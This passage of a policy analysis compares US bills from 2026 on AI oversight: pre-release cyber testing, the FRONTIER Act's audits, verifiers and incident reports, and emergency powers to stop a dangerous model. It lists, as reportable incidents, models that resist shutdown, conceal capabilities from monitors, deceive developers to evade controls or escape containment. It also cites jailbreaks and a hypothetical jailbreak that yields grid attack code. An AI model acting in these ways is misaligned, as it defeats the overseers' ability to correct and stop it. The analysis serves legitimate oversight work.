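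There is also a case for private testers. Gottheimer says that outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Congress could solve the clearance problem. Warner's bill, for example, would have the Commerce Secretary sponsor every member of the Risk Board, including those from outside government, for a Top Secret clearance. Capacity is harder to judge, but Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 suggests that some private testers are very capable. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private assessors to judge developers' safety measures.

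Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues for combining independent assessors with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer states a claim, for example that the public can't use the model to write working exploits, then gives the evidence, assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Aviation and energy companies already do this. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show why a release is safe instead of waiting for a tester to find a danger.

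That would suit a test regime in which failures prove little. The group also cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated "high" for cyber risk, without safeguards that some critics said the rating required. Even if the critics were wrong, an outside assessor could have settled the dispute before release.

But developers would probably pay private assessors, who would then have a reason not to upset a client. Private assessors also can't see classified intelligence without the government's help. Officials should keep the final judgment on dangerous cyber capabilities, though they could still use private laboratories for much of the work.

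### Staff and delay

The government would need to run several reviews at once. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber between April and November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also release models, and each review could last up to 60 days, so an agency could easily have half a dozen open.

CAISI's record of more than 40 assessments suggests that reviewers could handle the volume. But a mandatory review would take more work than a voluntary one because developers would contest the results. Most of the money now under discussion is not for these reviews. Senate appropriators want about $2.68 billion for CISA, $77 million more than in 2026, but CISA defends networks and would not run the NSA's reviews. Congress could charge developers a fee for each review, as it does with drug companies, so that the staff could grow with the number of models.

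Opponents say reviews would slow American companies. President Trump wrote in September that strongly implemented AI regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy," WLRN reported. Gottheimer says his bill isn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation" and would help the country "win the race the right way."

A sixty-day delay would hurt an AI developer but hardly ruin it. Nobody has reported lasting damage to OpenAI from its 12-day delay of GPT-5.6. Two months is more serious, because AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier. The delay would apply equally to American rivals, but a Chinese developer could release a competing model in the meantime. The review might also delay defenders who want to use the model to find flaws in their own software.

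Much of this delay is avoidable. A developer could submit a nearly finished model and keep working on the safeguards during the 30 days, and reviewers could then do a shorter check of the final version. Vetted defenders could use the model during the review, as in Warner's test-bed. The reviewers would be less certain of their findings, because the final model might differ from the one they examined, but the shorter check should catch large differences.

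### Company secrets

The weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable things its developer owns, and every copy is another target for thieves. The NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, so a company can fairly ask whether the agency would protect a model any better. For ordinary reviews, officials could bring their classified questions to the developer and work on its servers, with logs that both sides can inspect, so no copy would have to leave the building. If those questions were too sensitive to run on the company's machines, the developer could deliver a copy to a secure government site and watch officials destroy it afterward.

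Warner's bill allows closed meetings for proprietary information and limits what researchers may publish about it. But the board would include experts affiliated with AI developers, who would have to recuse themselves from matters in which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit." This may not cover a discussion of a rival's unreleased model, since the benefit of learning about it might be indirect. A rule that nobody from one developer may see another's material would be safer.

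### Model weights and the First Amendment

Requiring a review before someone publishes weights is legally riskier than requiring one for a hosted service, which is a commercial product. This is because courts applying the First Amendment are especially skeptical of laws that make people get permission before they publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put encryption programs online despite export rules, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Supporters of open models can argue that weights are similar to source code, since researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them.

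The counterargument is that nobody reads a model's billions of weights for their meaning, and the government is concerned with what they do when a computer runs them. Another appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Under that approach, a law limited to weights with a demonstrated ability to hack would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, and a better one than a ban on publishing any model above a certain size, which would also block harmless models. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

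If a court did treat the review as a license to publish, the procedure would matter as much as the danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short deadline and bear the burden of going to court, and that a judge must decide promptly. Gottheimer's 60-day limit and his rule allowing release after a missed deadline partly meet the first requirement. Adding quick judicial review and requiring the NSA to prove its case would help meet the other two.

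None of this would bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights from China. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That could protect government systems from a compromised model, but an attacker could still download the same weights and use them against anyone.

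## The FRONTIER Act: published safety rules, audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to developers and private firms, whereas the bills on pre-release testing would send models to government examiners. A developer would write and publish its own safety rules, pay outsiders to check them, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

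The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, the sponsors' 269-page draft from June, which they later split among several committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

### Which companies the Act covers

The Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it.

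| Tier | Threshold | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and registration with Commerce |
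| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | A licensed verifier, who judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

Revenue means all revenue, including an affiliate's, so Google's advertising income counts. AI spending includes security and testing as well as training.

Alder, a hypothetical company, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it earned $400 million and spent $3 billion on AI, so it is a large frontier developer, the middle tier. If its revenue grew to $6 billion and its AI spending to $9 billion, it would stay in that tier, because a company has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up.

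The June draft would have applied its strictest duty to more companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), any developer of the most powerful models with over $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an audit by a licensed auditor every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue would need only the lighter audit, because its revenue over three years would total only $1.8 billion.

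Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, objects that a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall in the top tier. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had anything to sell. With no revenue, it would also fail the middle tier's $50 million revenue test and land in the bottom tier, where it could train the most capable model of the year without needing a safety framework. King would let either revenue or spending trigger the top tier. The middle tier needs the same change.

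A rich parent company's revenue might not help either. The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it with one word.

### The published framework and the model report

A large developer's framework is its written plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three things:

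- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident," a thousand separate ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each could do $5 billion in damage without any of them coming close to it. Unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident, a framework could leave out what is probably the most likely way for criminals to use these models.

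In the framework, the developer has to explain what level of capability it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for that level, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It also has to explain how it protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework.

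The developer must then comply with what it has published, so breaking a safety promise would be illegal. Changing the promise would still be fairly easy, because a developer has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development. The Act would have allowed this as long as the new policy met the minimum requirements and Anthropic published its justification in time.

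Developers in all three tiers must publish a model report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report covers ordinary facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessments to report.

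The Act sensibly counts publishing the weights of a model that was previously available only as a service as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview would count, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model, and the checkpoint changed the model itself. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for such cases.

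Developers that release a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing the report, but they must send it to the Under Secretary by the release. If the Act had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would probably have had to report to Commerce when the first partners began using it, several weeks before the public announcement.

### Following the rules, and whether the rules are good enough

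Suppose Alder's framework promises one hacking test before each release. A compliance auditor would check whether Alder ran the test. A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would also assess whether one test is enough. Alder is in the middle tier, so it would need only the auditor.

The auditor gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its framework. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking, which might protect secrets but could make a thorough audit difficult. A company's security rules for verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", and Congress could apply that limit to auditors too.

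A verifier reports at least every six months and sends its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften them first. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any weaknesses. The verifier then has seven days to say whether those steps would be adequate, and the company sends the Under Secretary a summary within 30 days of the original report. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within a week. These rules apply to models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

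The Act is much weaker if the company refuses to fix the problem. It penalizes a company that doesn't respond to the verifier, but it doesn't clearly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. It refers to "corrective action obligations" and lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so a regulation might add that requirement. A company could still argue in court that Congress required only a written answer.

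Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing safety gaps early. Under the bill as written, the verifier refers a developer for a possible emergency order only when it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline, with a right to appeal, would deal with many cases long before that point.

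The test of adequacy is also lenient. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will contribute to a $50 billion attack. The expected damage is $500 million, so the model passes easily. A $10 million classifier might halve that risk, but the model would pass without it. Under a better test, the verifier would also check whether the company had skipped a safeguard that was clearly worth its cost.

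### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, must report a critical safety incident. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without authorization.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

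The developer must report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the developer monitors its models badly, those 72 hours may not start for weeks. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The bill's duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on law enforcement. A developer could read this to mean that it must report the most dangerous cases only to the police. The drafters surely meant developers to report these cases to both, and the bill needs a small wording change to make that clear.

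Most of these events count even if they cause no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets "loss of control" to include any model's escape from its testing environment. That seems reasonable, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and a company that quickly contained an escape might say it had never lost control.

The list has a more serious gap for dangerous cyber capabilities. Criminals could use a model for months without the developer having to tell the Commerce Department, even though it would have to report a model that escaped for an hour. If a customer used a model to break into a hospital and did $20 million in damage, the developer wouldn't have to report it, because nobody accessed the weights, the model did what the user wanted, and the damage was too small to be catastrophic. A jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5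 wouldn't count either. An intruder who used a restricted model through a stolen account, without reaching its weights, probably wouldn't count.

Large developers also have to send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. This would give officials some view of models that nobody outside the company has seen. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and planned to release GPT-5.6 in June, so a model could go from first internal use to public sale between two summaries.

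These reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Starting in 2028, Congress would get a yearly report with anonymous, combined information. Members of the public, including worried employees, could also report incidents, but the bill wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. The June draft included whistleblower protections.

A court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that a company violates the publication, audit or reporting duties. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, about a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company just above the top tier's revenue threshold. Failing to register carries a separate penalty of $10,000 a day. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill is stricter, with a minimum penalty of $1 million a day.

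### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and set them to cover the models and companies that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, which would be a reason to lower the threshold for operations, but the Under Secretary may only raise it.

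Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given hacking skill fell by two-thirds a year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^26 in 2027 and 3 × 10^25 in 2028. At that rate, developers could build an equally dangerous model within two years without any duty under the Act. The rate is hypothetical, but there is little doubt that the computation needed will fall.

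Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, could have the same effect sooner. The bill doesn't say to count the operations used to train the larger model, so the small model could gain much of the larger one's skill and stay below the threshold. The drafters did consider distillation elsewhere, since the section on emergency orders covers models trained on another model's outputs.

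The one-way rule does protect small companies from a regulator who might extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, promoted the bill mainly for its narrow reach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, he said it focused "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". A developer planning a training run also needs to know in advance which rules will apply.

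King suggests letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions, and covering any model that scores high enough on benchmarks chosen by Commerce. Benchmarks are better suited to hacking, where a model's skill matters more than its size. Congress could keep some control over both changes, since under the bill a new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after publication, which would give members time to block one they disliked.

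### Help that is "not publicly available"

The part of the definition that deals with weapons applies only when a model provides "assistance that is not publicly available". If a Chinese company has already published an open-weight model that is very good at helping people write exploits, an American company whose new model helps just as well could argue that such help is publicly available, so its own model's help doesn't create a catastrophic risk. The American company would still be a frontier developer and have to publish a framework, but the framework could leave out this danger, and the verifier would have no clear basis for objecting.

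A separate exclusion suggests that Congress wouldn't want this result. It covers information in a model's output that people can also find, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a public database of software flaws, but not to a rival's model. The weapons provision has no such limit.

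A developer would argue that Congress chose to rule out comparisons with rival models in only one of the two places. The government could reply that this reading makes the limit in the exclusion almost useless, because information matters mostly when someone is trying to build a weapon. If a developer can already escape the weapons provision by pointing to a rival model's help, it makes little sense to stop it from citing the rival model's information. The developer might answer that assistance differs from information, since debugging an attacker's code is more than giving him facts.

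The government's reading fits the whole definition better, but it isn't safe to rely on. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the provision as covering help "not otherwise publicly available". The extra word "otherwise" would stop a developer from claiming that its own release had made the help public, but it doesn't settle the question about rivals.

The argument would have been weak in July 2026 for the best exploit-writing models, because Kimi K3 couldn't produce a single complete exploit in the government's test. But if open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, a closed model's help could become "publicly available" while the developer is still selling it. The duty to guard against that kind of help would then end about half a year after release.

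A reasonable argument for allowing this is that safeguards on an American service protect people less if attackers can download an equally capable model. Anthropic made a similar point about the Fable 5 jailbreak. But allowing it would let the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone else. A hosted model may also be easier for a criminal to use than an open one, which needs expensive hardware or a company willing to run it.

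The loophole has limits even on the developer's reading. The provision on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight doesn't mention public availability, so a model that could carry out a catastrophic intrusion by itself would count regardless of what rival models could do. The loophole mainly matters when people use a model as a skilled assistant.

California's law avoids the problem because its test is whether a model gives "expert-level assistance", according to the text on Counsel Stack. But that part of the California definition doesn't list cyber weapons. Congress could solve the problem by keeping cyber weapons in the federal definition and adding the words "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons provision.

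### Paying the verifier, and what it can't stop

A very large developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, compared the June draft's audits to those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. In both systems, managers design the controls and an outsider attests to them. The outsider also has a reason to keep a large client happy.

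King expects competition among verifiers to improve quality, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer may also prefer a lenient verifier to a strict one. To guard against this, the bill requires verifiers to have a license and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check their findings. A verifier loses its license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also bans making compliance auditors' pay depend on the result of the audit.

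The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims can sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and they need clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost billions couldn't sue a verifier even if the verifier had lied. Some immunity makes sense, because few firms would enter this business if one mistake could ruin them, but this much removes a useful reason for verifiers to be careful. Having Commerce assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fee would address the conflict of interest more directly.

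The system also needs enough competent verifiers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says a market for them will take years to set up. The government office may also be slow to start. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, lists the Under Secretary's many jobs, from writing regulations to reviewing every developer's incident reports. The bill creates the position in its definitions section and authorizes no money for it. Its only fees cover the cost of registration.

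The burden on companies looks modest by comparison. Only developers that spend at least $1 billion need an audit, and the lowest tier's duties are mostly paperwork. One possible exception is a university that slightly retrains a very large open-weight model. The bill counts the original training run as well as the changes, so the university might accidentally become a frontier developer. Congress should exempt small modifications of someone else's model, unless they remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities.

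People who want testing before release have a stronger complaint, which is that a developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and no verifier has to examine the model first. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting before launch and suggests that either CAISI or independent verification organizations could do it. Using independent organizations would need only a modest change to the FRONTIER Act. Congress could require a verifier's opinion before a developer releases any model that crosses its own threshold for cyber risk, even if the developer remained free to disregard that opinion.

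The Act's supporters can reply that verifiers monitor a company continuously, including its internal use of models, and so may notice a danger before the company sets a release date. They can also argue that a bill without a licensing system is more likely to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him as calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

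### The November rewrite

By the end of November, Trahan was revising the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote on 1 December that her new version would widen the duty to report incidents and override fewer state laws. Developers would also face disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

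The rules on recursive self-improvement could matter for hacking even though they aren't about it. If AI systems do more of the development, people at the company may take longer to notice a new hacking skill. The July bill covers AI's role in development only partly, through the quarterly summaries and the verifier's work on internal use. Both deal with catastrophic risk, so a company that saw no such risk wouldn't have to say how much of its research was done by AI.

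The text of the rewrite doesn't appear to have been published by early December, so it's unclear whether the wider reporting duty would cover customers who use a model to break into computers. The published accounts don't mention any change to the one-way threshold or the words "not publicly available".

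## Powers to stop a dangerous model

Audits and incident reports can alert officials to a dangerous model, but officials also need a lawful way to stop it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. It later lifted the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate," according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) called this improvising with a blunt trade tool and argued that the government should not be inventing procedure during an emergency.

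Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic would each set a procedure in advance for stopping a dangerous model. They differ mainly in who decides and in whether a judge rules before the model goes offline or weeks afterward.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. No law now guarantees that they can, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan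 bill* (2026).

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

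The revenue test may leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until at least the January after its release. CISA could fix this by widening the definitions, which it has to update every year.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Outside structured testing, four kinds of event count:

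- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the model. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records and warn its users. Violating the law could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

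Lieu describes this as a power over a model that "poses a catastrophic risk." The text is narrower because it requires that an incident has already happened. Some of the listed incidents do no damage, so officials could act before any harm occurred if a model resisted shutdown. But if they expected criminals to use a model that follows instructions in an attack next week, they would probably have to wait for the attack.

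Lieu also says the response is graduated, with a shutdown as the last resort. The bill does require orders to be proportionate, but CISA only has to consider making companies build intermediate controls, such as the ability to disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. Congress should require those controls, because a company that can only switch off its whole service can't carry out an order to restrict just part of it.

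### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the House's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" but would not have to wait for an incident to occur.

The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today meets the test even if the disaster is years away. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

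The process starts with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. To issue it, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time.

The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

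No court can review the evidence for a provisional order until Commerce has issued a final one. Until then, a developer can only argue in court that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. June's export controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill Commerce could have imposed and lifted them before any court could review the evidence.

The public might not see such an order either. Commerce must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but a provisional order could lapse without being published. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

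### The clause that closes other routes

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could treat any other order issued on this ground as unenforceable and sue for a court ruling confirming that.

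This clause would stop Commerce from using the export statute to shut down a model because it feared the model was about to enable a catastrophe. But the clause depends on the official's reason, so an official who cited a less than catastrophic danger, such as theft of company secrets, could still try to use an export-control letter.

Officials would face stricter limits when they feared a disaster than when they feared something minor, which is a little perverse. A judge could look past the stated reason for an order, because the clause applies if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. It would be simpler for the clause to cover any order based on a model's dangerous capabilities.

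The clause would also conflict with Lieu's bill. Suppose Congress passed both as written, and Homeland Security ordered a model shut down after an incident because it feared a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the order was unenforceable, since H.R. 9917 never mentions section 8. Congress would need to add a cross-reference.

### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a court could suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft. The full text doesn't appear to be public, so the details come mostly from Politico's account of a copy it obtained.

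The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of disaster on the FRONTIER Act's scale (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, the same deadline the FRONTIER Act sets for its verifiers.

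The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be regulated by the bill it drafted. The company was also the target of the June order, which the draft would have prevented. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate bill on hold. The dispute was reportedly in part about continuing injunction powers for the Commerce Department.

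Anthropic's interest is therefore clear, but the draft would give the government a firmer power over hosted models than it has now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that, under the draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge before a model could be stopped.

### A hosted model that helps strangers attack power grids

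Suppose a company called Birch runs a frontier model on its own servers and earned $2 billion from it last year. On a Monday, its staff discover that strangers have used a new jailbreak to get working attack code for the control systems of several power grids, though there have been no blackouts yet.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
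| Proof needed | A covered incident has occurred | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size |
| Earliest stop | Monday, if the misuse counts as an incident | Monday | When the judge rules; no reported deadline |
| Duration | No set limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Not reported |
| Review | Homeland Security reconsiders within 5 days of a petition; an appeals court can review the order | Commerce holds a hearing; a district court can review only a final order | The judge decides before the stop |

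Homeland Security would have a hard time justifying an order on Monday, because nobody has died and nothing has broken. Its best argument is that the definition of loss of control includes a model behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure. The jailbroken model arguably fits that definition if Birch had told it to refuse the requests it carried out. Birch could answer that the model had no goal of its own and did what its users asked.

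The argument would fail if a hired tester had found the jailbreak before anyone else used it, because the bill excludes structured testing. Homeland Security would then have no power to act on a danger that a careful company had looked for and found early.

Commerce would have an easier case under the FRONTIER Act, since an attack on several grids could plausibly injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The department could order Birch to block all work on industrial control systems, or to serve only vetted customers until the company had a better safeguard. Birch's main defense would be that its model's assistance doesn't count as "not publicly available," because an open-weight rival gives the same help.

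But Commerce would first have to learn of the problem, and customer misuse that hasn't caused a catastrophe isn't a reportable incident under the FRONTIER Act, so Birch might not report it. If Birch is large enough to need a licensed verifier, the verifier would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill would require Birch to report within 15 days, but only if the misuse counted as an incident.

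Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce's lawyers would take the evidence to court. If the draft keeps the ordinary federal rules, a judge could stop the model within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, without hearing from the other side. The order could last up to 14 days.

The draft bill's wording could cause more trouble than the timing. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the draft mirrors language in California's laws. California's definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the draft copies that limit, an attack that people direct themselves might not be covered, and the judge would have to refuse an order to stop the model.

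Even stopping the model on Monday afternoon would leave the attackers with the attack code they already had. Somebody would need to warn the utilities quickly, but neither H.R. 9917 nor section 8 requires this. Lieu's bill does require a warning to the model's users, but that would include the attackers. CISA already shares warnings with utilities, so officials should have to involve CISA immediately, whichever department issues the order.

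### The same model with published weights

Suppose Birch had published the model's weights the previous Friday. By Monday, people in many countries could have copies on their own machines. Birch couldn't shut those copies down and often wouldn't know who had them.

In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC interview posted on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu said his bill, as written, wouldn't affect open-weight models. That is true of downloaded copies, but the bill also covers companies that operate a system for others, even if they didn't develop it. A large cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting Birch's model could have to stop serving it after a covered incident. This could be useful because many attackers lack the hardware to run a frontier model themselves.

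A FRONTIER Act order could make Birch take down its download page and stop offering the model. It would also bind Birch's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with Birch. A website that distributed the weights for Birch might have to remove them, but a stranger who independently uploaded another copy probably wouldn't.

The order would formally apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would help if Birch tried to release the same model under a new name. It would do little about someone unconnected to Birch who retrains a downloaded copy, because the order would not bind that person, even though it covers the retrained model.

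The reports about Anthropic's draft don't explain how it treats published weights. A judge could presumably order Birch to stop distributing them, but couldn't make thousands of unknown people delete their copies. The same would be true if someone had stolen a closed model's weights.

Taking down the download page may still be worthwhile in the first hours, when few people have a copy. After that, patches and better-protected power grids matter much more than any order to Birch. The model can be stopped completely only before publication. Section 8 could be used then, since it covers development and internal use.

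If courts treat model weights as speech, a 45-day order against publishing them, with no court review of the evidence, would be easy to challenge under the First Amendment.

### Agency control and court control

An official who can switch off a company's main product has great power over that company. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials might abuse such power. When Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, the department declared the company a threat to its supply chain.

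Requiring a judge's approval wouldn't make emergency orders impossible, because judges won't always side with a developer. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Trump administration's ban on government use of Anthropic's technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* reports that the court thought the Pentagon had likely exceeded its authority and failed to consider less intrusive measures. But an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, MeriTalk reported.

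The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce too much power for the first 45 days. The Secretary issues the provisional order, can choose the hearing officer and makes the final determination. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. A company about to launch a product might accept almost any demand to avoid losing 45 days of sales, even if it expected to win in court later.

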